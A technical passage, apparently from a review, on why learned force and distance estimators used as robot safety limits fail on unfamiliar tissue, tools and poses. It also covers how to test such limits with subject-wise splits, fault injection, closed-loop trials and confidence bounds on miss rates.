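Gaussian processes and tree ensembles also have default outputs for unfamiliar inputs. A Gaussian process estimates a value from the training examples near the input. When the input is far from all of them, the estimate returns to a preset value, the prior mean, with a wide uncertainty interval around it. A tree ensemble combines many decision trees that each sort inputs into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions. An input beyond the training range falls into an outermost group, so the output stays at the value learned there.

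In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared models that predict the heating needs of buildings. The models were trained on glazing ratios up to 25% and tested at 40%, where the true average was 25.4 kWh/m². Two tree-based models stayed at 22.8, the value they had learned at 25%. A group of ReLU networks continued the upward trend to 24.5, and the Gaussian process fell back to 21.9. All the predictions were too low, which would be the dangerous direction for a sensor enforcing a force limit.

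An output that stays at the edge of the training range is not always dangerous. A tree ensemble stuck at its highest value will trip the 3.2 N limit if the training data include plenty of forces well above that limit, but it can't if the training forces stop at 3 N.

Networks with bounded units also level off. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) notes this for tanh units, whose output stays between −1 and 1. But the level may be hard to predict. When Rocha and colleagues trained a network with sigmoid units, which are also bounded, on *x*² between −3 and 3, it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the training values went no higher than 9. Designers can also limit the output directly, as Ghiasi and colleagues did by restricting their distance estimate to the range in the simulated data.

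| Model | Output far from the training data | Direction of failure | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network with images as input, squared error | Often drifts towards the mean label | Reads high forces too low and short distances too high | Asymmetric or quantile loss, or an abstain output |
| ReLU network with few inputs | Continues in a straight line | Reads too low if force rises ever more steeply; otherwise depends on the curve | Training data beyond the trip level and in every direction of movement |
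| Gaussian process | Returns to the prior mean, with a wide interval | Dangerous if the prior mean is on the side where the limit does not act | Prior mean on the stopping side of the trip level |
| Tree ensemble | Stays at the value learned at the edge | Reads too low above the highest training forces and too high below the shortest distances | Plenty of training examples past the trip level |
| Network with bounded units or output | Levels off | Dangerous if it levels off before the trip level | Output range that extends past the trip level, and tests of where the output settles |

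### Penalising dangerous errors more heavily

If an estimator is likely to drift towards a constant, the designer can try to make that constant a safe one. One way is to train with a quantile loss, in which each newton of under-reading adds *q* to the loss and each newton of over-reading adds 1 − *q*. The constant that minimises this loss is the value that a share *q* of the training forces fall below. If 5% of the training forces exceed the trip level of 3.2 N, any *q* above 0.95 puts the constant above that level, so an estimator that drifts all the way will stop the robot. Partial drift is also harmless when the true force exceeds 3.2 N, because any reading between that force and the constant is above the trip level too.

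With *q* = 0.97, training penalises under-reading about 32 times as heavily as over-reading, but on familiar tissue this restricts the robot much less than one might expect from that ratio. The input there narrows down the force, and the network learns the 97th percentile of the forces consistent with that input. When the tool is pulling gently, this is much lower than the 97th percentile of all forces. If the forces consistent with the input scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of 0.3 N, the estimate is about 0.6 N too high, so the robot stops at a true force of around 2.6 N instead of 3.2 N. The designer may recover some of that range, since an estimate that leans high needs a smaller allowance for under-reading.

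An asymmetric squared error works similarly. It gives under-readings more weight, which raises the constant above the mean. The designer can calculate from the training labels whether the constant is above the trip level. For a distance limit, over-readings get more weight instead, and the constant must be below the trip distance.

These calculations give the constant, but the network's output may not move toward it. Lawal and colleagues trained networks with a quantile loss to produce intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On familiar data, the intervals contained it 90% of the time, averaged over seven datasets, but under the most severe shifts they contained it only 46% of the time. These networks had few inputs, and Kang and colleagues do not claim that the outputs of such networks drift toward the constant.

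### Letting the network abstain

The designer can also give the network an option to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained image classifiers to predict the reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right category, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so abstaining is better. These classifiers abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct answer in its training data.

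In a force limit, the same rewards would produce the wrong default. Suppose the network predicts the reward for letting the robot continue, which is 1 if the force is below the trip level and −4 if it is above, while stopping always gives 0. If 5% of the training forces are above the trip level, the average reward for continuing is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, so without information from the input the network would let the robot continue. Stopping becomes the default only if the penalty for continuing above the trip level exceeds 19, and the penalty has to be larger still if high forces are rarer in the training data.

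A system that can abstain may still give an output when it shouldn't. One method that Lawal and colleagues tested withholds its interval when too few calibration examples resemble the new input. Under the severe shifts, it abstained on 85% of test points on average. In a test on concrete older than any in the training data, it gave an interval only 3% of the time, and these 95% intervals contained the true strength in 67% of cases. The method also needs a batch of new inputs to measure resemblance, and a robot may not have one when it first touches unfamiliar tissue.

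### Choosing the prior mean

With a Gaussian process, the designer can set the default output directly through the prior mean. A prior mean of 5 N would trip the force limit, and one of 0 mm would trip a distance limit. A common choice is the mean of the training labels, which brings back the original problem.

An ordinary network has no such setting. If the designer subtracted 5 N from every label before training and added it back to the output afterwards, the optimal constant solution would also fall by 5 N, and the correction would return it to 1.2 N.

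Even in a Gaussian process, how soon the estimate returns to the prior mean depends on the kernel, the function that sets how quickly a training example's influence fades with distance. The kernel that does best on familiar data may not do best on unfamiliar data. On data from a ship's gas turbine, Lawal and colleagues' standard kernel gave intervals that contained every true value at speeds above the training range, but the intervals were twice as wide as the whole range of values. Intervals from the kernels that did best on familiar data contained only 80% of the true values. On the building data, choosing kernels by their performance on familiar data raised the share from 8% to 48%.

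All these remedies require the input to differ detectably from the training data, and some dangerous inputs do not. Suppose a vision network has been trained only on the softer of Abdelaal and colleagues' two identical-looking silicone samples. The other sample is 2.7 times as stiff. When it stretches by the same amount, the image is familiar and the features are just as strong, so the output does not drift towards a default. If force is proportional to stiffness, a stretch that takes 2 N in the softer sample takes 5.4 N in the stiffer one, but the network still outputs 2 N.

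## How learned force estimators fail on new tissue, tools and camera views

Video shows how far tissue has moved but not how stiff it is, as with the two silicone samples in the previous section. A network that estimates force from images can only apply the stiffness of the tissue it was trained on, or estimate stiffness from the tissue's appearance.

### One deformation, two forces

*Optical force estimation for interactions between tool and soft tissues* (Neidhardt, Mieling and colleagues, 2023) gives the elastic modulus, a measure of stiffness, as about 18 kilopascals for normal heart muscle and about 55 for fibrotic (scarred) muscle. Pressing a tool to a depth that takes 1 N in healthy muscle therefore takes about 3.1 N in scarred muscle, but a network trained on healthy muscle estimates 1 N for both. In scarred muscle, its estimate would reach the 3.2 N trip level from the earlier example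 only at a true force of 9.8 N, nearly twice the 5 N at which harm begins.

If scarred and healthy muscle look alike, adding scarred muscle to the training data would only partly help. With equal amounts of each, a network trained with squared error learns the average force for that dent, about 2 N, so it reads 1 N too high on healthy muscle and 1 N too low on scarred muscle. In scarred muscle, the 3.2 N limit would act at a true force of 4.8 N, which leaves almost no room for the tool to stop.

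Neidhardt and colleagues tested learned force estimators on gelatin blocks of seven stiffnesses. They pressed a tool into each block, recorded the deformation with optical coherence tomography (OCT), and trained a separate network for each stiffness. The networks overestimated the force on gels softer than their training gel and underestimated it on stiffer ones, and the errors were largest where the stiffness differed most. When a network trained on gel about as stiff as healthy heart muscle was used on gel about as stiff as scarred muscle, its average error could be 20 times as large.

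One proposed remedy is to measure the tissue's stiffness as well. Before pressing, the tool's tip vibrates against the surface 1,000 times a second, which sends a shear wave through the tissue. The wave travels faster in stiffer tissue. The OCT scanner tracks the wave, and the network receives the wave's speed along with the images.

To test this, Neidhardt and colleagues trained networks on six of the gels and tested them on the seventh. They report the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight. Adding the wave speed reduced this error from 144 to 91 millinewtons for networks that received full three-dimensional scans. For networks that received only the shape of the surface, which is closer to what a camera could provide, the error fell from 217 to 97 millinewtons.

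The improvement was smaller on stiff gels, where it matters most for a force limit. With surface data, the error fell by 81% on the softest gel but by only 46% on the stiffest. Waves travel faster in stiff material, so their speed is harder to measure accurately.

The networks, trained only on gelatin, also worked on chicken hearts outside the body. Adding the wave speed to surface data reduced the error from 130 to 51 millinewtons. The hearts looked identical but varied in stiffness, so appearance would have been a poor guide. But the system measures stiffness at one spot before the tool presses, and would have to measure again whenever the tool moved to different tissue. So far it also handles only pushing, not pulling.

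### A controlled test on a da Vinci research robot

In *Toward Force Estimation in Robot-Assisted Surgery using Deep Learning*, Chua, Jarc and Okamura compared force estimates from images with estimates from the robot's own signals. A person steered a da Vinci Research Kit to pull and press on a thin sheet of silicone over a sponge, while a force sensor under the platform recorded the true force.

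The researchers trained a vision-only network on single camera images and a state-only network on 54 numbers describing the robot's positions, velocities, forces and torques. A combined network received both. They compared these networks with a physics-based model of the robot and a recurrent network that uses a sequence of images and robot signals.

The training data came from three sideways positions of the camera and robot base, plus one lowered position of the platform. The tests added other positions, a different pair of forceps, and a stiffer silicone dyed red. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in newtons, averaged over the three directions of force.

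| Estimator | Central set-up | Unseen material | Unseen tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-only network | 0.306 | 0.521 | 0.517 |
| Vision-only network | 0.496 | 1.837 | 0.740 |
| Combined network | 0.317 | 1.067 | 0.488 |
| Recurrent network, images and state | 0.453 | 0.900 | 0.567 |
| Physics-based model | 0.713 | 0.851 | 0.850 |

These errors have no sign, so they don't show how often an estimator read too low, the dangerous direction for a force limit.

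On the red silicone, the vision-only network output only a constant bias, whatever the force. This resembles the drift towards a constant described in the previous section, which can prevent a force limit from ever triggering.

The red silicone differed from the training material in both stiffness and colour, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. If only the stiffness had differed, the estimates should still have risen and fallen with the deformation, but on the wrong scale, as with the gelatin blocks. The estimates didn't vary, so the unfamiliar appearance was probably a large part of the problem.

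The combined network had about twice the error of the state-only network on this silicone, even though it received all the same robot signals. It condenses each image into 30 numbers, combines them with the 54 from the robot, and passes them all through further layers. Training on familiar silicone fixed the weight given to the image features, and nothing in the design reduces that weight when the image is unfamiliar. Adding a camera to improve average accuracy may therefore make the estimate worse on new tissue.

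The combined network did best with the new tool. Chua and colleagues think the images made it less dependent on the mechanics of one instrument. But its lead over the state-only network was small. Both tools were also forceps of similar size that grip tissue in much the same way, so scissors or a hook might be harder.

The physics-based model was the least accurate on familiar silicone, but its error rose by only 19% with the new material or tool. A stable error is easier to allow for in a trip level than one that more than triples on new tissue, but an error of about 0.85 N would still take up much of the robot's working range.

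The experiment is less informative about camera views, because the camera and robot base moved sideways together, by at most 4 cm. The vision-only network's error stayed between 0.46 and 0.52 N across these positions. Chua and colleagues still call the network sensitive to viewpoint, because its error varied more in the direction in which the image gives the least sense of depth. The network also tended to underestimate force in that direction, even in the central set-up. Underestimates are dangerous when the network is used to enforce a safety limit, because the true force can exceed the limit undetected. The paper has few other results that show whether estimates were too high or too low.

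The vision-only network's error also rose above 0.7 N when the platform was lower, because the operator had pressed harder there. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the image providing less information once the tissue is heavily compressed. Leaving out compression forces above 5 N brought the vertical error nearly back to its usual range, but a limit meant to stop the robot at high forces can't leave those cases out.

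The networks that used robot signals were more sensitive to height. The combined network's error was 0.29 N at the platform's lowest position in the training data and 0.52 N about 6 mm below that.

Chua and colleagues did not collect enough data to test whether the differences between networks were statistically significant, and they warn that the small training set may have caused overfitting. The ranking of networks with similar scores could easily change in another experiment. The vision-only network's failure on the red silicone is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

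Silicone is also easier for a vision network to interpret than living tissue, which glistens and has irregular marks. A surgical camera moves and zooms more than the experiment's camera did, and the tissue around an organ provides less distinct landmarks than the experiment's fixed background. These differences could make a vision network perform worse in surgery, although Chua and colleagues note that the marks on real tissue might also help it.

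### Training on two datasets

An obvious remedy for a network that fails outside its own laboratory's data is to train it on data from several laboratories. *DaFoEs* (De Iturrate Reyzabal, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines Chua and colleagues' recordings with a new dataset from a different robot arm. The new dataset contains 90 clips of forceps pushing on silicone with two stiffnesses and several layer structures.

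Networks trained on only one dataset did well on that dataset and badly on the other. The error grew most when networks trained on the new data were tested on the da Vinci data, where it was about 23 times as large (an increase of 2,218%). The researchers attribute this to the different camera angle and to the da Vinci's more complete robot signals. When they trained on both datasets, the average relative error was 5% for recurrent networks and 12% for the others.

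However, the test clips came from the same two datasets, one from each. A network can do well on them by learning those two set-ups, without performing any better on a third. De Iturrate Reyzabal and colleagues say that at least one more dataset, with different hardware, would be preferable for testing whether the method generalises.

They also trained networks on one stiffness from each dataset and tested them on the other. Most networks did slightly better than in the ordinary test, which is surprising given what Neidhardt and colleagues found. The researchers suggest that narrower training made the networks more specialised, but that doesn't explain why they did well on a stiffness they hadn't seen. The researchers say they need more experiments before drawing conclusions, and this result isn't enough to show that force estimators can handle unfamiliar stiffnesses reliably.

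The results at peak forces matter more for a safety limit. The non-recurrent networks were less accurate near the highest and lowest forces, and only the recurrent ones reproduced the full range of forces in a clip, which suggests that the others underestimated the peaks. With mixed training, one image network had an error of 0.64 N at these extremes without recurrence and 0.18 N with it.

Recurrent networks are slower, though. They produced about 12 estimates a second, compared with 80 for the others. This adds nearly 0.07 s to the delay, which in the earlier example causes an extra error of about 0.7 N, more than the improvement at the peaks.

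### Three estimators from 2026

Newer estimators are often more accurate, but their tests cover different kinds of unfamiliar input, and few of them report whether the estimated force was too high or too low.

In *Exploring video recognition models for force estimation in small bowel surgical retractions*, Wang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained video networks on recordings of a robot pulling on a silicone bowel with a standard grasper. They made 50 recordings, each with its own camera angle, and bent the bowel into five shapes. Pulling forces reached about 5 N, and the better networks had errors of about 0.3 N both on shapes and on camera angles missing from the training data. This is good evidence that a network can stay accurate under moderate changes of view. But the robot never pulled along the camera's line of sight, the direction in which Chua and colleagues' network underestimated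 force.

Wang and colleagues did not vary the material in their own experiment, but they retrained their networks on Chua and colleagues' data. On the red silicone, the errors were 1.10 to 1.18 N, well below the older vision-only network's 1.84 N. These errors were still more than twice the retrained networks' average errors of 0.40 to 0.50 N across the different positions. On the unseen tool, the errors were 0.73 to 0.80 N, about the same as the older network's. Wang and colleagues recommend complete retraining when the material or set-up changes, which is hardly practical for each new patient. They don't report whether the networks overestimated or underestimated the force.

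The way Wang and colleagues cleaned their force data could also be a problem for a safety limit. They replaced any reading more than 1.5 times the previous one with the average of the readings before and after it. They reasoned that the robot's planned movements couldn't cause such a jump, so it had to be an error, but a slip during surgery could cause one. If the force rose from 2 to 4 N between readings and stayed there, the first 4 N reading would be changed to 3 N in the training data.

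Yang, Boone and colleagues combine a force sensor in the instrument's shaft with a network that removes the cable forces. They trained the network on automated recordings, fine-tuned it with a person steering the robot in two arm positions, and tested it in a third. The error was below 0.2 N sideways and about 0.3 N along the shaft, nearly the same as in the familiar positions. A comparison network that used only signals from the robot's joints did much worse. During rigid contact, its error in one sideways direction rose from 0.29 to 0.84 N.

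The shaft sensor doesn't depend on what the tissue looks like. Yang, Boone and colleagues tested soft and rigid contact, but the training data included both. They did not test the network on a new material or with a different type of instrument.

In the researchers' plots of force along the shaft, the estimate sometimes levels off at high loads and so is too low, but they give no table of signed errors. Although the forces at the tip stayed below 5 N, compression from the cables brought the load on the sensor to within 15 N of its overload limit of roughly 100 N. The researchers say the system is usable up to 6 N at most and note that cutting and suturing can involve more than 10 N along the shaft.

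Their published accuracy also depends on smoothing. A filter replaced each estimate with the median of a 0.71-second window that included estimates before and after it. A robot can't use future estimates, so a live version of the filter would have to wait about 0.35 s. In the earlier example, this delay would add 3.5 N of force before the robot stopped. A median filter also removes peaks shorter than about half its window, so the robot could miss a brief peak that should trigger the limit.

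Yang, Boone and colleagues found that their estimate of force along the shaft relies heavily on the torque of the motor that pushes the instrument in. Friction at the incision can disturb this torque. Mazidi and colleagues use a network to separate this friction from the force at the tip. The dangerous error is to overestimate the friction, because the network then underestimates the force at the tip. For example, if the sensor outside the patient reads 5 N and 1 N of that is friction, the true force at the tip is 4 N. If the network attributes 2.5 N to friction, it outputs a tip force of only 2.5 N.

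Mazidi and colleagues used a mannequin containing tissue-like objects. A patient's abdominal wall may rub against the instrument differently, so friction could change between the laboratory and the operating room. Their main result, a mean absolute error of 0.01 N, is for reproducing forces at the surgeon's hand. It doesn't measure the accuracy of the friction removal, and because it is an absolute error, it doesn't show whether the reproduced forces were too high or too low.

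### Detecting excessive force on a pig's kidney

A limit needs only a correct decision about whether the force is too high, even if the estimated force is not accurate at every moment. Masui, Kume and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-based estimation of manipulation forces by deep learning of laparoscopic surgical images*, tested this decision on three pig kidneys outside the body. They pressed each kidney with forceps in eight ways that differed in force, direction and position. For each kidney, they trained a network on seven of these and tested it on the eighth. They counted an estimated force above 0.5 N as excessive, a provisional threshold based on earlier research and discussions among surgeons.

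With the whole image as input, the network correctly judged whether the force was above or below a 0.5 N threshold in a median of 73.7% of video frames. When software cropped the image to the area around the forceps' tips, this rose to 86.4%. The full-image network had responded to parts of the scene far from the contact, so cropping probably removed misleading background. Cropping did not significantly improve the force estimate itself, whose median error was above 0.5 N.

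Masui and colleagues don't separate missed excessive forces from false alarms, so the 86.4% accuracy doesn't show how often the alarm would miss a dangerous force. If the force were excessive in 20% of frames, an alarm that never sounded would be 80% accurate. An alarm with 86.4% accuracy would miss 68% of the dangerous frames if all its errors were misses, and none if they were all false alarms.

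Each network was also trained and tested on the same kidney, with the camera fixed, so the test did not include an unseen organ. A new kidney could differ in stiffness, and cropping the image would not correct for that. Cropping also requires another network to find the forceps tips, which could fail if blood or tissue hides them.

### Choosing the inputs

Each set of inputs makes an estimator less sensitive to some changes and more sensitive to others. Some entries in the table follow from how the estimator works rather than from a direct test.

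| Inputs | Less affected by | Exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Friction in the cables and at the incision | New stiffness or appearance, forces along the line of sight, heavy compression |
| Robot joint signals | Tissue colour, lighting, blood on the lens | New tools, new arm positions, friction at the incision |
| Images and joint signals | Moderate changes of tool | Unfamiliar images, which can spoil an otherwise good estimate |
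| Images and measured stiffness | Differences in stiffness between tissues | Errors in the stiffness measurement, especially in stiff tissue |
| Force sensor in the shaft and joint signals | Tissue appearance, new arm positions | Overload of the sensor, friction at the incision for forces along the shaft |
| Force sensor outside the patient, with learned friction removal | Tissue appearance | Friction unlike that in the training data |

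Which signals a force estimator should use depends on what is likely to change during the operation. If the robot will touch scarred or diseased tissue, images alone are a poor basis for a force limit, because the tissue may be stiffer than it looks, which would make the estimate too low. Joint signals or a force sensor in the shaft are probably a better starting point. A designer who wants to add images should compare the estimator with and without them on tissue absent from the training data, because the version that is more accurate on familiar tissue may be more dangerous on new tissue.

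## Testing the limit rather than the average error

Ghiasi and colleagues built a network that estimates the distance between two robot arms and is meant to trigger a warning when they are less than 200 mm apart. They tested it in simulation and on two real arms. On 7,382 simulated poses kept out of the training data, its average error was 28.7 mm. Its R², the share of the variation in distance that the estimates account for, was 0.940. The arms were less than 200 mm apart in 304 of these poses, and the network would have given a warning in 302 of them.

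The results on the real arms were much worse. The table shows four poses in which the arms were less than 200 mm apart. The last column gives the distance that the researchers calculated from the arms' geometry, without a network.

| Measured distance (mm) | Network's estimate (mm) | Geometric calculation (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 178 | 662 | 150 |
| 115 | 669 | 118 |
| 163 | 690 | 114 |
| 110 | 704 | 170 |

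No warning would have sounded in any of these poses. The geometric calculation was off by up to 60 mm, but it would have triggered the warning every time.

A 200 mm limit is too small to allow for errors as large as the network's. The network estimates the distance between the arms' centre lines, and the researchers estimate that 200 mm between these lines leaves about 50 mm between the arms' surfaces. An over-reading larger than that gap can let the arms touch without a warning. The four over-readings ranged from 484 to 594 mm.

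The hardware test included six other poses, but the paper's tables conflict on several of them, with measured distances that in places differ by a factor of ten. The paper also describes two network designs, and it is unclear which one produced the hardware estimates. The good simulation results come from a retrained network. If the hardware estimates came from the older one, the retrained network might do better on real arms, but these four poses would not show whether it does.

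### Why the simulated test missed the problem

Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the over-readings to the training data, in which few of the random poses brought the arms close together. They call this a clear limitation and propose adding more close poses, penalising errors at short distances more heavily, and accounting for the thickness of the arms when calculating the distance.

A shortage of close poses is probably not the whole explanation. Close poses were just as rare in the simulated test data, yet the network caught nearly all of them. If the same network was used in both tests, something must have differed between the simulation and the real arms.

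One candidate is the position of the arms' bases. The researchers varied the second arm's position relative to the first in the simulation, but left it out of the network's inputs because the bases stayed fixed during the experiments. The network receives only joint angles, so it returns the same distance for the same angles wherever the bases are. The bases probably didn't vary much in the training data, because an R² of 0.940 would otherwise have been hard to reach. The estimates could then be wrong in most poses if the real arms stood somewhere else. The geometric calculation used the measured base positions, which may be why it did better. This is a guess, but a tester could check the effect by moving one base 100 mm and repeating the same poses, which would usually change the true distance but not the estimate.

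Kim and Park (2023) write in *PairwiseNet* that learned distance models perform much worse on complicated systems such as multi-arm robots, and that engineers must retrain them after even slight changes to the robot's surroundings.

The choice of inputs may also have hurt the network at close range. The researchers dropped six of the 14 joint angles, mostly from the wrists, because R² hardly changed without them. But R² reflects all poses, and 96% of the test poses were not close. Dropping the wrist angles could therefore barely change R² even if those angles matter a lot when the wrists are about to collide.

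Testing on a random split of simulated data can't reveal most of these problems, because any mistake in the simulation affects both the training and test data.

### Splitting the data by patient, specimen, tool and device

Randomly splitting recorded data into training and test sets can be even more misleading. Neighbouring video frames or scan slices are almost identical, so the test set can contain near-copies of training examples.

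In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) measured this effect on OCT images. They trained the same type of network twice on each dataset, once after splitting the data into training and test sets image by image, and once after keeping all images from a subject or scan in the same set. On one retinal dataset, accuracy was 90% with the first split and 60% with the second. Another retinal dataset, downloaded more than 14,500 times, came with a ready-made split in which 92% of the test data overlapped with the training data. Accuracy was 91% on that split and 67% when no subject appeared in both sets.

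The same thing happens with other signals. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, a network appeared to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain recordings with 99.8% accuracy when segments from the same person could appear in both the training and test sets.

A force estimator could benefit in the same way if it had learned the stiffness of a particular piece of liver that also appeared in the test data. In surgery it would be used on a liver that was not in its training data. The tester should therefore keep all recordings of one patient or specimen, including those from different days, on the same side of the split between training and test data. Tampu and colleagues warn that even separating whole scans isn't enough if several scans cover the same tissue.

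The test should also include tools and robots that the estimator wasn't trained on. Two forceps of the same model can differ in cable tension and wear, and an estimator that uses motor currents may have learned the friction of one robot. Testing only on the laboratory's robot can't show how the estimator will perform on the hospital's robot.

### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose a laboratory has recorded ten specimens with each of four tools, which makes 40 combinations. It holds back two specimens and one tool, and trains on the 24 combinations that include none of them. Of the remaining 16, six pair a new specimen with a familiar tool, eight pair a familiar specimen with the new tool, and two pair a new specimen with the new tool. The laboratory can then measure the effect of a new specimen, of a new tool, and of both together.

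Changing one property at a time helps to find the cause of a failure. In Chua and colleagues' experiment, a third silicone sample with the new colour and the old stiffness would have shown whether the colour alone caused the network's errors.

Combined changes matter because an estimator may cope with two changes separately but fail when they occur together. If it relies on images when the tool is unfamiliar and on joint signals when the tissue is unfamiliar, it can rely on neither when both are new. Five factors, each either familiar or new, give five single changes and ten pairs, which is a manageable number to test. Testing all 32 combinations is harder, so the tester might add only those likely in surgery, such as a bleeding organ under dim light.

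Each condition, such as a type of tissue, needs its own result. If a limit misses 30 of 300 dangerous approaches on one type of tissue and none of 2,700 across nine others, the overall miss rate is 1%, but surgeons operating on the first type face a miss rate of 10%. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from software that outlines instruments in surgical video. The software's average score over all frames hid much lower scores in the two most important and complex phases of the operation.

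### Sampling near the trip level

Random test data contain few cases near the trip level. In the simulated test of the distance network, only 4% of the poses had distances below 200 mm, so an alarm that never sounded would have been right 96% of the time.

Those 4% may also have been easy cases. The network's errors averaged 28.7 mm, with almost no bias. If the 304 close poses had been spread evenly between 0 and 200 mm, with errors of that size, the network would probably have missed about 22 of them, but it missed two. Either the network was more accurate at short distances, or most of the close poses were so far inside the limit that an error of 30 mm would not cause a miss.

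A tester can settle this by choosing poses deliberately, for example several hundred between 150 and 250 mm. The example force limit from earlier sections trips at 3.2 N to prevent harm at 5 N, so most test forces should be between about 2 and 7 N. Some should be higher, because an estimator whose output levels off may seem accurate at 3 N but fail at 6 N.

Test results should also include the size of each miss. An estimate of 205 mm at a true distance of 195 mm and an estimate of 704 mm at 110 mm each count as one miss, but the arms in the first pose will probably trigger the warning a moment later.

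### Injecting faults

Some dangerous inputs are too rare to wait for, so testers create them deliberately, a method called fault injection. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) defines each fault by the variable it changes, the false value it inserts and how long it lasts. In its experiments on a simulated RAVEN II, a surgical research robot, the faults altered the instrument's position and jaw angle in recordings of normal movements.

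For a learned force sensor, a tester could freeze the camera image for half a second while the tool keeps moving, reduce a torque signal by 20%, or blur part of the image as blood on the lens would. The tester could also replace the sensor's estimate with 1.2 N, the average training force in the earlier example. This imitates an estimator that has drifted to a constant, and shows whether anything else stops the robot before the actual force reaches 5 N.

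The timing of a fault matters as well as its size. Zhang (2026), in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, studied false data that an attacker might insert at three points in the robot's command and sensing signals. The way the resulting deviation was spread over time strongly affected how easily a monitor could detect it. The same may be true of accidental faults. A check for sudden jumps could catch a 3 N drop in the estimate between two frames, but it would miss the same drop spread over ten minutes.

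A tester should count an injected fault as a successful test only if it demonstrably changed the estimate or the robot's behaviour. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes 2,146 fault injections on the RAVEN II across 45 scenarios. Most of the faults either had no visible effect on the robot's behaviour, for instance because the false value was within the normal range, or crashed or stopped the system before it had fully logged the effect. The tester should therefore record the outcome with equipment that keeps working when the robot's software crashes.

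### Running the whole robot

Recorded data can show what the estimator would have returned, but not what the robot would have done next. In a closed-loop test, the estimate controls the real robot, the robot's movement changes the next input, and the limit has to stop the motion. The test also exposes delays from filters, software and brakes, which a test on recorded data leaves out.

Errors can build up in closed loop. When a low force estimate makes the controller press too hard, the tissue deforms more, and the next image may be less like the training data. A recording made with a good estimator does not include this extra deformation.

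The test needs a reference sensor that the estimator doesn't use, such as a force sensor under the tissue or an optical tracker for the arms. It also needs a separate cut-off in case the limit fails, and expendable tissue or silicone. The tester then drives the tool towards the limit at several speeds, including the fastest that the robot allows. Ghiasi and colleagues list closed-loop tests on real hardware as future work. Their comparison with real arms used stationary poses, so it could not show how quickly a warning would come.

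### Four measures for a safety limit

Average error is a poor measure of whether a limit works. These four measures are more useful, and a designer should have all of them for each test condition.

| Measure | Definition for a force limit |
|---|---|
| Missed-trip rate | Share of dangerous approaches in which the robot doesn't stop before the force reaches the harmful value |
| Worst under-reading | Largest amount by which the estimate falls short of the true force, at forces near and above the trip level |
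| Time to trip | Time from when the true force passes the trip level until the robot is at rest |
| False stops per procedure | Number of stops in a normal operation while the true force is below the trip level |

A dangerous approach is one that would have reached the harmful value if the limit had not acted. The missed-trip rate includes late stops as misses, since the tissue is injured either way. For a distance limit, the smallest safe clearance replaces the harmful force, and the largest over-reading replaces the worst under-reading.

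The allowance *e* in the trip-level formula is the worst under-reading measured. This tends to grow with more measurements, so a test of 20 approaches is more likely than one of 300 to miss a large under-reading. If 300 approaches are independent, the tester can be 95% confident that their largest under-reading exceeds at least 99% of those that would occur in the same conditions.

Time to trip combines the effects of error and delay. In the example with a trip level of 3.2 N, the force rises by 10 N per second, so the robot has 0.18 s to stop before the force reaches 5 N. An estimate that reads 0.8 N too low uses up 0.08 s of this, and the robot's delay uses the other 0.1 s. The tester should report the slowest cases, because the average can look acceptable even when some approaches exceed the limit. If the average time to trip is 0.15 s but a tenth of the approaches take 0.25 s, the force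 in those reaches about 5.7 N.

Tests should count false stops per procedure because a low rate per frame can still mean many stops. A two-hour operation at 30 frames a second has 216,000 frames, so if the estimate is wrongly above the trip level in 0.1% of them, that is 216 frames. Many of these would probably be consecutive, and each run would cause only one stop, but even 20 stops would be too many for most surgeons.

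Missed trips and false stops must also be measured at the same settings. Otherwise a developer could report few misses at a strict trip level and few false stops at a loose one. Zhang avoids this by fixing an alarm rate that would be acceptable in surgery and finding the smallest instrument deviation that the monitor can detect at that rate. A designer could similarly allow one false stop in ten operations, for example, and measure how many dangerous approaches the limit misses.

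### What two misses in 304 can show

Two misses in 304 is a rate of 0.66%, but another set of 304 poses might have produced none or five. An exact 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.1% to 2.4%, and at the upper end the network would miss one close pose in 42.

The interval applies only to poses from the same simulation. If the miss rate on the real arms had been 2.4%, the chance of missing four independently chosen close poses in a row would be about one in three million. The four poses above are not a random sample, but chance is still a very poor explanation for the misses. More simulated poses would have narrowed the interval without making it more relevant to the real arms.

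The usual formula for a confidence interval breaks down when a test produces no failures at all, because it gives an interval from zero to zero. The rule of three is a simple alternative. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

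For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ (here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718…), so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a miss, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided there were more than 30 cases. For fewer trials, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

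*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses how to include earlier knowledge. Strong evidence that failures are rare would lower the upper bound on the failure rate. For a learned sensor on new tissue, though, that evidence often comes from simulation or familiar data, and the distance network's simulated results would have been a very bad guide to its performance on the four hardware poses.

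### Why video frames are not independent trials

The *n* in the rule of three must count independent trials. Suppose a tester makes ten dangerous approaches and records each for 10 s at 30 frames a second, giving 3,000 frames. If the estimator is right in all of them, the rule appears to put its failure rate below 0.1%. But all 300 frames of one approach show the same tissue, tool and lighting, so if the estimator is right in one, it is probably right in the next. Counting approaches instead gives *n* = 10, and a failure rate as high as 26% is still compatible with the result.

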